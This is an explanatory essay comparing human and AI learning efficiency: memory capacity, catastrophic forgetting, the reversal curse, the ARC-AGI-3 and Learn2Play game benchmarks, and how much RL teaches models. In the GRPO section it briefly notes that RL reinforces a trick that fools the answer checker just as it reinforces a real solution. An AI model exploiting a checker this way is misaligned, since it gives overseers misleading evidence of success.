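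Estimates based on the brain's hardware are far higher. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* allows one bit for each of $10^{15}$ synapses, after reducing the raw figure tenfold for redundancy. At that rate, the 150 trillion synapses assumed earlier would hold $1.5\times10^{14}$ bits. When a critic challenged the 1986 estimate in *Cognitive Science*, Landauer (1988) described it in the title of his reply as an estimate of what people remember, "Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities". In the original paper, he had suggested that people may recall facts flexibly because the brain has so much more hardware than it needs to store them.

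Language seems to take up very little of human memory. In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimated that an English speaker stores about 12.5 million bits of information about the language. Word meanings account for 12 million of these bits and syntax for about 700. They assumed that a meaning can be described by 300 independent features at one bit each, so the estimate could easily be several times too high or too low.

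| What the figure measures | Bits | Gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| A person's knowledge of English (Mollica and Piantadosi) | $1.25\times10^{7}$ | 0.0016 |
| Everything a person remembers (Landauer) | $10^{9}$ | 0.125 |
| A trillion-parameter model, facts seen 100 times (Allen-Zhu and Li) | $10^{12}$ | 125 |
| The same model, facts seen 1,000 times (Allen-Zhu and Li) | $2\times10^{12}$ | 250 |
| The same model, random strings (Morris and colleagues) | $3.6\times10^{12}$ | 450 |
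| Possible storage in the brain's synapses (*Grandmother cells*) | $10^{15}$ | 125,000 |

A large model can therefore store thousands of times as much as Landauer estimates a person remembers, but hundreds of times less than the brain's synapses might hold. The comparison with Landauer's estimate favors the model, because it compares the most a model's parameters can hold with what people have actually learned.

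If the synaptic figure is closer to the truth, people might have room to keep a record of nearly every experience. *Graceful forgetting* (2025) describes memory researchers as split over whether they do. The arguments against it are that it would take more storage, that a larger memory is harder to search, and that much of what happens is not worth keeping. If Landauer's figure is closer, people discard almost everything. He thinks they remember two bits per second, while the retinas send 12 million by the earlier estimate. Efficient learning would then depend a lot on choosing what to keep.

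### Fast learning, slow learning and forgetting

Storing a new memory quickly can damage old ones. Neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys an earlier ability. In Stern and colleagues' experiments, the grid patterns disappeared this way once the models began learning from text.

A network with two parameters is enough to show why. Suppose it outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and both parameters start at zero. Task A is to output 1 when the input is (1, 1). Gradient descent raises the parameters equally until both are 0.5. Task B is to output 0 when the input is (1, 0). Training on B alone lowers $w_1$ to 0 and leaves $w_2$ at 0.5, so the network now gets B right but outputs 0.5 on A. The network could do both tasks with $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$, and training that alternated between A and B would have found that solution.

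James McClelland and colleagues argued in 1995 that the brain avoids this problem by having two learning systems. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (Liu and Kim, 2026) summarizes their complementary learning systems theory. In this theory, the hippocampus stores specific experiences quickly, while the neocortex slowly learns patterns that hold across many experiences. The hippocampus can later replay a new memory among older ones, for example during sleep. Much like alternating between A and B, this lets the neocortex learn from the new memory a little at a time. A person can therefore remember a new colleague's name the same day, before the neocortex has learned it, without forgetting other people's names.

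Developers can use replay too, by mixing old training examples with new ones, but they have to keep the old data and pay to train on it again. They can also make smaller changes to the parameters, which protects old knowledge but makes the model learn more slowly.

These difficulties are one reason that companies don't update a model's parameters after each conversation. Another is that the same parameters usually serve all its users, so a detail from one person's conversation could appear in somebody else's. If you tell a chatbot your sister's name and then start a new conversation, the model has no record of the name. The company may have kept a transcript and may train a later model on it, but the current model can't use the transcript unless some software gives it the text. Memory features in products such as ChatGPT save notes or search old conversations, then add what they find to the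 new input.

### Knowing a fact in only one direction

A model can't always use a fact stored in its parameters. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, each worded in 30 different ways. If the description came before the name in training, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time. If the name came first, it could do so 0% of the time, and it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. When asked to supply the description from the name, the model was correct 0.1% of the time if the description had come first in training.

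Next-token training explains much of this. When a model trains on "Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*", each adjustment makes the title more probable after the name, but doesn't directly make the name more probable after the title. The model can correctly reverse such a statement when it appears in the context window, but it doesn't perform that inference during training.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It could name a parent 79% of the time. Given one of those parents and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. Some of this gap might have come from training not to reveal private information, but models without that training had the same problem. Fame probably matters as well, since texts about Tom Cruise sometimes mention his mother but few texts begin with her.

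Researchers have found partial remedies. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, and got much better results on reversed questions for the same compute. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports a 50% success rate for a one-billion-parameter model after changing only the mix of fine-tuning examples, without reversing any text. The problem is milder in models that learn to fill in hidden words, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) proposes a mathematical explanation.

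The problem is wider than reversals. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the same documents in its context window. On Berglund and colleagues' celebrity facts, the model answered nearly every reversed question correctly with the documents in context, and almost none after fine-tuning. In a separate test, it had to combine pairs of statements, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". Fine-tuning helped a little, and having the documents in context helped much more.

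The difference was smaller when the facts formed a larger structure. Lampinen and colleagues took real facts about animals and objects and replaced the words with nonsense. After fine-tuning on these, the model did better than chance on reversed questions. This may be because it could infer the answers from related facts. For example, a model that has read that eagles have wings can guess that they are birds. But when the only fact the documents gave about a category was which larger category it belonged to, the model struggled to infer the rest, even with the documents in its context.

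In these comparisons, the model had the same prior knowledge whether it was fine-tuned on the documents or given them in context. The new information was also the same, except that on the largest datasets only an eighth of the documents were in context. The unequal-comparison reading of the gap in sample efficiency therefore can't explain why fine-tuning did worse. The same network gets less out of a document through ordinary training than it can when the document is in context. This is evidence for the better-algorithm reading, though it concerns how flexibly models use new facts, which is only part of the gap.

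Lampinen and colleagues tried a simple remedy. They showed the model its training documents, had it write down rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, and then fine-tuned it on these as well. This often worked better than putting the documents in context. It is another way to gain sample efficiency by using more compute, and it somewhat resembles the replay in McClelland's theory, in that the model goes over an experience again before its slow store learns it. But someone has to decide which inferences the model should write down, without being able to foresee every use of a fact.

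### What retrieval can add

*Latent learning* (2025) starts from old experiments in which rats exploring a maze seemed to learn things that were irrelevant to their current goal but useful later. A network trained on one goal tends to store what that goal requires, in a form tied to the original task. With an episodic memory, the learner can retrieve the original experience and reason about it with a new goal in mind.

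Liu and Kim tested a simple version of this with small GPT-2 models. Their system stored the network's internal representation of each passage of training text, along with the token that came next. When predicting a new token, it looked up the most similar stored passages and combined what had followed them with the model's own prediction:

$$p = 0.25\,p_{\text{retrieved}} + 0.75\,p_{\text{model}}$$

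Retrieval improved language models' scores for rare words on questions from BLiMP and similar grammar tests. A model trained on 50 million words of child-directed speech got 88% correct on relative clauses made of common words, but 48% on those with rare words, about what guessing would achieve. Retrieval raised its score for rare words to 65% and barely changed its score for common ones. It also raised the rare-word score of a larger model trained on web text from 41% to 70%.

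These gains came mostly from retrieving sentences with the same structure. Retrieving sentences that were similar only in meaning often made performance worse. Liu and Kim also mention an earlier result in which the same technique did not improve the prediction of rare words in ordinary text, so the benefit may be specific to tests like these.

The system also needs a lot of storage. Fifty million words are about 67 million tokens, and this model represents each one with 768 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, saving them all takes about 100 gigabytes, while the model itself takes a quarter of a gigabyte. The system has to search this collection for every new token.

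Giving models an episodic memory would probably not be enough to let them learn language from as few words as a child hears. Some people who lost most of their episodic memory to brain damage in early childhood have still learned speech, reading and general facts to roughly normal levels. Their slow learning system must therefore be very good at extracting knowledge without a full record of events. Retrieval seems more promising for tasks these people find hard, such as remembering what happened yesterday or what someone asked them to do.

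### Learning after release

Saved notes are the simplest way to let a model retain what it learns after release. A coding agent can write down how a project works and read the notes at the start of its next session, and a game-playing agent can do the same between attempts. People can read and correct the notes, and they carry no risk of catastrophic forgetting. But notes take up room in the context window, and adding more doesn't always help. Lampinen and colleagues found that documents began to interfere with one another as more were added to the context. The model also has to predict which information will be useful later. A carpenter's notes on planing a board would not give a novice the carpenter's skill, and a model's notes on a professional skill may be inadequate for the same reason.

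Test-time training changes a model's parameters during use, but only temporarily. Given several worked examples of a task, the system sets one aside as a practice question, trains the model to answer it from the others, and repeats this with each example in turn. It then answers the real question. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, with ten examples per task, this raised accuracy on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 50.5% to 57.8%. Each new task requires a small training run. The system discards the changes afterward, so it learns more from the examples but doesn't accumulate skill from one task to the next.

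*Nested Learning* (2025) describes a more ambitious model called Hope. It has a series of memories that update at different speeds, rather than one store that changes with every token and another that never changes after training. Information could in principle move gradually from the fast memories to the slow ones, as it does in the brain according to complementary learning systems theory. The experiments include language modeling, continual-learning tasks and questions about long documents. Success on these would show that the design can absorb new material, but a model that learned on the job would have to keep doing so for months, as a worker does, without losing the skills it was released with.

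## People and AI agents learning unfamiliar games

A person can learn a small video game in ten minutes, so games are a convenient way to compare how people and models learn. If a game is new and its rules are secret, neither the person nor the model has practised it. Both bring plenty of prior knowledge, so the comparison is fairer than one between an adult and a network with random weights. Researchers can also count the actions each learner takes, which measures the extra data needed for one new task but leaves out lifetime data and compute.

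### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of such games, released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded. Chollet also designed the benchmark, which applies his idea that intelligence is how efficiently one acquires skills. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the benchmark works.

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and in some games can click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy and teaches the basics, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

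The foundation hired game developers and restricted what they could use. A game may rely on knowledge that people acquire very early, such as that objects persist and collide, that shapes can enclose other shapes, that things fall, and that some objects pursue goals. It may not use letters, numbers, recognizable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". The developers considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also wanted random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they made exceptions for the easy first levels.

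There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, which are harder and deliberately unlike the public set. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 of the private games.

### The human baseline and the score

Ten members of the public tried each game, usually for no more than 20 minutes. The 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two people had completed every level. The foundation bases its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games on this requirement, so the claim doesn't imply that a typical person can solve all of them, or even most.

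For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they took. The baseline is the middle count, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number of people finished. If four out of ten people finish, the baseline is the third-lowest count, so seven of the ten either took more actions or never finished. With so few finishers, one person who took unusually few or many actions can also shift the baseline a lot.

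An agent's score on a level is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. If the baseline is $h$ actions and the agent takes $a$, the score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If the baseline is 20 actions and the agent takes 40, it scores $(20/40)^2$, or 25%. The foundation stops an agent that has used about five times as many actions as people need, so a completed level scores at least about 4%.

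Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15 for the last. An agent that takes twice the baseline number of actions on every level scores 25% for the game. An agent that does this on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores $\frac{1+2+3}{15}\times 25\% = 10\%$. No agent can score more than the total weight of the levels it has completed, so one that finishes four of the five scores at most 67%.

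The cap of 1.15 lets an agent gain a little from beating the baseline without letting one lucky shortcut dominate the score. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the maximum for a level as 115%, but its formula squares the 1.15, so the maximum is actually 132%. An agent that finished the first four levels in 17 actions each, where the baseline was 20, could therefore take 33 on the fifth and still get 100% for the game, compared with only 23 if the maximum were 115%.

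Squaring also means that an agent that succeeds slowly scores little more than one that fails. Suppose an agent completed the first level of every game in 73 actions, compared with 20 for people, and never completed another level. Its score would be 0.5%, the same as the best model's when the benchmark came out.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Grok 4.20 | 0.1% |
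| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.4% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

A harness is the software around a model that gives it each observation, passes on its actions and controls what it can remember. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features for managing the context window. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) still reported the same two scores in late October.

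An earlier experiment suggests why the harness makes such a difference. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI tested its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with two changes. One kept the model's reasoning from earlier turns, and the other, compaction, condensed long sessions to fit in the context window. With both changes, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

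A model that loses its reasoning after each turn has to write down what it learns about a game, whereas a person who spends ten moves working out that a blue tile rotates things can remember it without notes.

The 62.7% therefore measures how well Astra can learn when it has to take its own notes. If it finished every level at a uniform pace, it took about 26% more actions than the baseline, but it could also have got the same average by matching people in most games and getting stuck in others. The 99.9% means that it matched or beat the baseline in nearly every game when it could retain more of its experience. The model's parameters were the same in both cases, so the 37-point difference doesn't come from additional training.

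The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it treats them all alike. But the Provider Adapter seems closer to a person's situation, since people don't forget their reasoning after every move.

A harness may contain some of the answer. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concludes that a hand-designed harness can help with games like those its designers had seen and do nothing for others. This concern applies less to general settings for keeping and condensing a record, because they contain no strategy for any particular game.

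### Similar games in training, and the cost of thinking

Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The foundation suspects this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which used static grid puzzles. While solving one of these puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly called color 3 green and color 6 magenta, although its instructions mentioned neither the benchmark nor its color code.

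Keeping the test games private prevents a model from memorizing them, but a company could generate thousands of other games with hidden rules and use RL to teach a model how to approach such games. This might explain part of the rise since March. If so, Astra still learned each new game from little extra data, but it had more relevant prior knowledge than the March models. Many human players had also played video games before, though probably not thousands with hidden rules.

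An agent can also think for as long as it likes before each move, because the score counts only actions that affect the game. Astra's run on the Standard harness cost $26,000, or about $470 per game. The foundation paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session in which they played about nine games, plus $5 for each one they solved, which comes to about $20 per solved game. Price is a crude measure of compute, but Astra clearly cost far more than the human testers. Extra computation may explain much of its efficiency in actions, as with the training methods that save data.

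### Learning over several attempts

ARC-AGI-3 gives each player one attempt, whereas *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much players improve over repeated attempts. It consists of 20 text games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch gets you promoted but working hard doesn't. Players choose from a list of actions and receive a score at the end of each attempt. They get ten attempts at each of the five hardest games and five at each of the others. In half the games, the characters or layout change with each attempt while the rules stay the same.

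The researchers recruited college students, with 21 to 30 playing each game. They took each player's best attempt and scaled the scores so that 100 was roughly the best achievable:

| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Gain from early to late attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
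| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| Average person | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 |

Li and colleagues emphasize that the best people beat the best agent. But they picked the best of more than 20 people separately for each game, after seeing the scores, whereas each agent's result is an average over three independent trials. The average participant's best attempt was worse than the best attempt of every agent except GPT-5 Mini in one harness. The average participant also improved less than the leading agents, though more than many of the weaker ones. I would therefore not treat the study as evidence that people in general learn these games better than agents do.

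Factors other than learning ability may have held back the average participant. The students couldn't use code, while many of the agents could. In a game about testing a mysterious machine, agents did well by writing programs to work out the machine's rules. Some students also seem to have lost interest. In the same game, one of the two top players ran 40 tests in the first attempt and none in the last, and the other stopped testing after the second attempt.

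People seemed to explore more widely than agents. In the games that stayed the same, the top three people's action sequences had an average similarity of 0.54 from one attempt to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.66 for agents running Claude Opus 5. After a disappointing attempt, people set a new personal best on the next one 33% of the time, and agents did so 22% of the time. The second comparison is weak because the figure for people comes from only 39 disappointing attempts, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The agents also included a version that forgot everything between attempts, and did not include the best agent, Claude Code.

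In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, Claude Opus 5 failed at one combination, decided that valuable gems of that kind could never be combined, and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points out of a possible 791. An agent that relies on a safe strategy can have a better average than the top human player and still never find the best solution.

Summarizing experience can make this worse. One system rewrote its own instructions after each attempt, and after one combination failed, it forbade many others it had never tried. A full record of earlier attempts at least lets a model reconsider a bad conclusion. With the model Kimi K3, keeping that record worked at least as well as every method for extracting lessons from it. With Claude Opus 5, however, two of those methods produced better best attempts.

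One complaint about ARC-AGI-3 is that its visual format favors people, who see shapes at a glance, while a language model has to find them among 4,096 cells. In Learn2Play's text games, where the format probably favors models, the average person does worse than most agents. But these games differ from ARC-AGI-3's in too many other ways for the comparison to measure the effect of format. The foundation argues that perception isn't the obstacle, since Claude Opus 4.6 could score 97.1% on one visual game with the right harness. That score shows the model could perceive that game well enough to play it, but not that it perceives every game as easily as a person does.

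### Finding a solution and using it again

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on the kind of games that Tsividis and colleagues used to test EMPA, the program with built-in knowledge of what game rules can look like. Thirty-two people played six games in a brain scanner, with nine levels per game and 60 seconds per level. They saw colored squares with abstract symbols, while the models received each object's color and position as text, which made perception easier for the models. The eight open models came from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, and all were trained to reason step by step before acting. Their instructions included general hints about how to discover rules.

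When the models won a level, most took about as many steps to get their first win as people did. The researchers measured how far each learner's distribution of steps was from people's on a logarithmic scale. The distance was 0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, the closest model, 3.07 for the RL agent DDQN, and 3.22 for EfficientZero V2, an RL agent that had matched people in many Atari games. If the logarithms are natural, these distances correspond to factors of roughly 1.3, 20 and 25. If they are base 10, the factors for the two RL agents are more than 1,000. Botos and colleagues describe the RL agents as needing orders of magnitude more experience.

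Much of that difference must come from prior knowledge. The RL agents started with random weights, while the language models had already been trained on text about keys, doors and enemies and needed no training on the games. This fits well with the interpretation that the comparison is unequal.

However, the step counts include only the levels that a learner won, so a learner that wins easy levels and fails hard ones can look quicker than it is. People won 75% of their levels, despite the time limit. The most successful model, DeepSeek V3.2, won 65%, and the smallest Qwen model won 11%. Models had particular difficulty with games that required them to guide other characters.

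People also learned more from their first win. When they repeated a level they had won, they typically took 32 steps, while the models took 45 to 88. Some models replayed their first route exactly, including detours, even when their written reasoning had mentioned a shorter one. Such replaying was less common in the larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models, so it is probably not a basic limitation of language models.

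Activity inside the language models predicted activity in people's brain scans about ten times as well as activity inside the RL agents did, but the correlations were only about 0.1 at best. The researchers recorded the language models' activity while the models read descriptions of a human player's situation, without reasoning or choosing a move. The similarity is therefore in how people and models represent a game, and doesn't show that they learn it the same way.

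### Spotting an opponent's pattern

In some games, players already know the rules and only have to learn how an opponent behaves. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 411 people who had played 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against simple programs. Some of the 15 programs followed a fixed pattern 90% of the time, such as playing the move that beats their own last move or the player's. Others looked for patterns in the player's moves.

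Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against the fixed patterns. They reached a nearly optimal win rate sooner, though people eventually won about as often. The smaller GPT OSS 120B got worse as the game went on, perhaps because it couldn't make good use of a long history.

To find out why, the researchers used an automated search for short programs that predicted each player's moves. The best simple program for people counted how often the opponent played each move, while those for the Gemini models counted how often each move followed each other move. If an opponent cycles through rock, paper and scissors, each move comes up a third of the time, so the first count is useless, but the second reveals the pattern within a few rounds. The program for people could still learn from which of its own replies tended to win, though more slowly, and this would explain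 why people caught up.

Wang and colleagues caution that these programs describe behavior and may not match what happens inside a person or a model. Part of the difference may be simply that the models could look back over earlier rounds in their context windows, whereas people had to remember them. Many texts also discuss rock-paper-scissors strategy, so the models had prior exposure to the game. Even so, people don't have a general advantage at learning from few examples, and models may need fewer when a task requires keeping track of many exact events.

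### Learning a game by changing the parameters

In most of these experiments, the language models learned in context. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need* (Onoda, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) instead studied WARC, a network that learns a new game by changing its parameters. WARC has only 35 million parameters and had previously been trained on recordings of people playing other ARC-AGI-3 games. Given a recording of a new game, it predicts what the screen will look like after each action, then adjusts its parameters using the latest moves and a sample of earlier ones.

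Most of the screen stays the same from one move to the next, so a program that predicts no change would get 98.8% of the cells right. The researchers therefore scored WARC only on the cells that a rule had changed. They identified 69 recurring rules in 20 games, such as "a tile rotates whatever lands on it", and counted how many times each rule had applied before WARC could predict its effects. A rule counted as learned once accuracy reached 80% and stayed there until the recording ended.

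WARC learned about four-fifths of the rules, half of them within about 80 exposures. With its parameters fixed, it learned only one in seven. A version that started from random weights averaged 35% accuracy over all exposures, compared with 69% for the version pretrained on other games. Recordings of more games helped much more than additional recordings of the same games.

After 10 to 19 exposures to a rule about a key press, WARC could predict the effect in unfamiliar positions about 80% of the time, so it was not just memorizing. But it also overgeneralized. After learning how an object moves, it often predicted that the object would pass through the first wall it met.

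The study has no human count to compare with the eighty exposures, which seem like a lot for a person. The recordings stop when the player completes the second level, so players had often learned enough to complete two levels from the same moves that WARC watched. However, they might not have been able to predict every changed cell, such as those in a counter at the edge of the screen. They also started with far more prior knowledge than a small network trained on 16 or 17 games.

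Good predictions were not enough to play well. Adding WARC to a simple program that sought out unfamiliar situations raised the program's score on the public games from 0.15% to 0.46%. Replacing WARC with perfect predictions raised it only to 1.39%. The program didn't try to work out the goal, so even with perfect predictions of what each action would do, it had no way to choose the ones that led toward winning.

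## What reinforcement learning teaches a model

Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from whether an attempt succeeded, which WARC's predictions left out. Training makes whatever a model did in its better-scoring attempts more likely, without any explanation of why it worked. A score contains very little information, yet AI companies have used RL to greatly improve models' abilities in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about how so little information can produce such large improvements, and about whether the resulting abilities are new.

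### One update, step by step

Take a mathematics problem with a known answer. The model writes eight complete solutions, and a program gives each one a score of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose two are right. A widely used algorithm called GRPO then compares each score $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average score, 0.25, and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation, 0.43. The result, called the advantage, is 1.73 for each right solution and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training changes the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

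$$\sum_{i=1}^{8} \hat{A}_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to solution $y_i$ of problem $x$, and $\nabla_\theta$ picks out the change in the parameters that raises it fastest. The update pushes up the probability of every token in the two right solutions and pushes down that of every token in the six wrong ones. A good idea, a pointless detour and a trick that fooled the checker all get the same push if they appear in a solution that scored 1.

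If only one solution had been right, its advantage would have been 2.65, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight had been wrong, every score would have equaled the average, so every advantage would have been zero. The model would then have learned nothing from the problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

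RL therefore can't directly reinforce an attempt that the model never makes, and it may make that attempt even less likely. Suppose a model has three methods for solving a kind of puzzle. It uses method A, which always fails, 70% of the time. It uses B 29.9% of the time and C 0.1% of the time, and both work. The chance that it tries C at least once in eight attempts is under 1%. Training makes B more likely, and because the probabilities have to add up to 1, A and C both become less likely. In the simplest version, with one adjustable number for each method, C falls to about 0.04% by the time B reaches 96%.

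Language models are less rigid than this, because different methods share parameters. If C resembles B, reinforcing B may also make C more likely, even though the model has never tried C in training.

### How many bits an attempt can give

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, and Patel both argue that RL is an extremely inefficient way to learn. They count bits of information. Suppose the model has a probability $p$ of giving the right answer. If a developer shows it the answer, it can gain $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is more the less it expected that answer. If it has to guess and gets only a pass or fail, the most it can gain on average is the entropy of that result:

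$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Pass rate | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from a pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Above a pass rate of one half, a pass or fail is more informative. But Patel argues that this range covers only a small part of training. If each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same compute, as scaling laws suggest, a model that starts at 1 in 100,000 spends most of its training at pass rates so low that a pass or fail carries almost no information.

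Long rollouts reduce how much a model can learn from each token in RL. Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that pretraining offers up to 16 bits of information per token at first and about 3 for most of the process. RL offers at most one bit for a whole rollout. If the model uses 10,000 tokens of reasoning per problem, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than pretraining's 3. A programming task that takes a person an hour and a half might take a million tokens, and RL would then offer 3 million times less per token than pretraining. The RL figures assume that the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeded only once in 1,000 attempts, RL would offer nearly 90 times less information than these figures suggest.

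Ord notes that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less in either kind of training. He adds that developers can give partial credit, which carries more than one bit, and that much of what a model learns in pretraining is of very little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

### Few bits about the right thing

In July 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge centered a reply on that last point. He had at first found the argument from bits convincing, but it seemed to imply the opposite of what happens. RL often takes a pretrained model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in a few hundred or a few thousand steps, sometimes with clear gains in the first ten. His explanation is that RL's few bits all concern success at the rewarded task, while nearly all of pretraining's bits concern something else. For example,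 predicting a particular word in the middle of a solution may not affect whether the answer is right.

Millidge also compares RL with fine-tuning a model to copy its own successful solutions. Copying gives the model feedback on every token, so it would easily outperform RL if the number of bits were what mattered, but he says it does worse in practice.

The changes that RL makes can be tiny. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), researchers kept nearly all of a 7-billion-parameter model fixed and used RL to train just 13 numbers (26 bytes). The model reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, within 5% of the score from training all its parameters. Fine-tuning on worked solutions did best when it could change at least a million parameters. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* likewise suggests that RL can use fewer trainable parameters than fine-tuning on large datasets.

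Millidge's comparison between ten steps of RL and ten steps of pretraining is weaker evidence than it seems. A step of RL usually includes many rollouts. With 1,024 in each, as in an experiment described below, ten steps could supply up to 10,000 bits. The model has also already been pretrained when RL begins, so the comparison counts only the extra data, like counting a teenager's driving lessons but not everything they learned before. Millidge recognizes this, and he thinks older game-playing agents needed millions of hours because RL had to teach them everything, including how to see, whereas a person or a pretrained model needs only a small adjustment.

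The score is also noisy. A right answer doesn't show which of 10,000 tokens contributed to it, and a solution may fail only because the model forgot to put its answer in a box. Millidge accepts that individual scores are noisy but claims that they point toward the right goal on average.

If he is right, RL should produce fast gains where the model already succeeds sometimes, and little improvement where it almost never does. This would explain why companies have added a stage called mid-training, in which a model practises next-token prediction on examples of the kind of work that RL will later reward. RL should also produce uneven abilities. Ord expects this too, and gives the example of a DeepMind program that was superhuman at Go but couldn't play tic-tac-toe against a child.

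### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a single geometry problem to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with RL. Alibaba had already trained this small model heavily on mathematics. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

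Another problem that worked well was about the wind's pressure on a sail. The untrained model could already solve nearly all of it. Out of 128 attempts, 57.8% ended in 12.7, the correct value, and 6.3% ended in 12.8, the slightly wrong value in the answer key. So the model was rewarded often enough for RL to start, as Millidge's account requires.

But much of the gain had little to do with the reward. Wang and colleagues repeated the sail experiment with different answer keys, and also with no reward at all. In that case, they kept only an extra term that pushes the model toward more varied output:

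| Training on the sail problem | Best score on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Rewarding 12.8 | 74.8% |
| Rewarding 12.7 | 73.4% |
| Rewarding 4, a wrong answer the model sometimes gave | 57.0% |
| Rewarding 929725, which the model never gave | 64.4% |
| No reward, only the push for variety | 63.4% |

More than two-thirds of the improvement required no information about the right answer. The untrained model often failed in trivial ways. On one test problem, it began repeating the word "Highlight" and never gave an answer. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the gain to fixing such formatting problems, both in their own experiment and in full-scale RL. Another model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, improved only from 40.8% to 45.8% when trained on the sail problem, and to 43.2% when trained on all 1,209 problems.

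Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reduced the effect of format by accepting a right answer in any box in the solution. A 7-billion-parameter version of the same Qwen model scored 64.5% before training, compared with 51.0% in Wang and colleagues' tests. Ordinary RL then added 11 to 13 points, compared with 28 in Wang and colleagues' tests. The two teams' tests differed in other ways too, but much of the apparent gain in mathematical skill was probably existing skill that the stricter scoring had missed.

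Training on a single problem also took more attempts than it might sound, because the model tried the problem 1,024 times per step, or about 2 million times over the whole run. Before step 100, it was already getting the problem right almost every time, so it could learn little more from whether each answer passed or failed. Its scores on other problems still kept improving for over a thousand steps. When training didn't encourage variety, those scores improved little after step 150.

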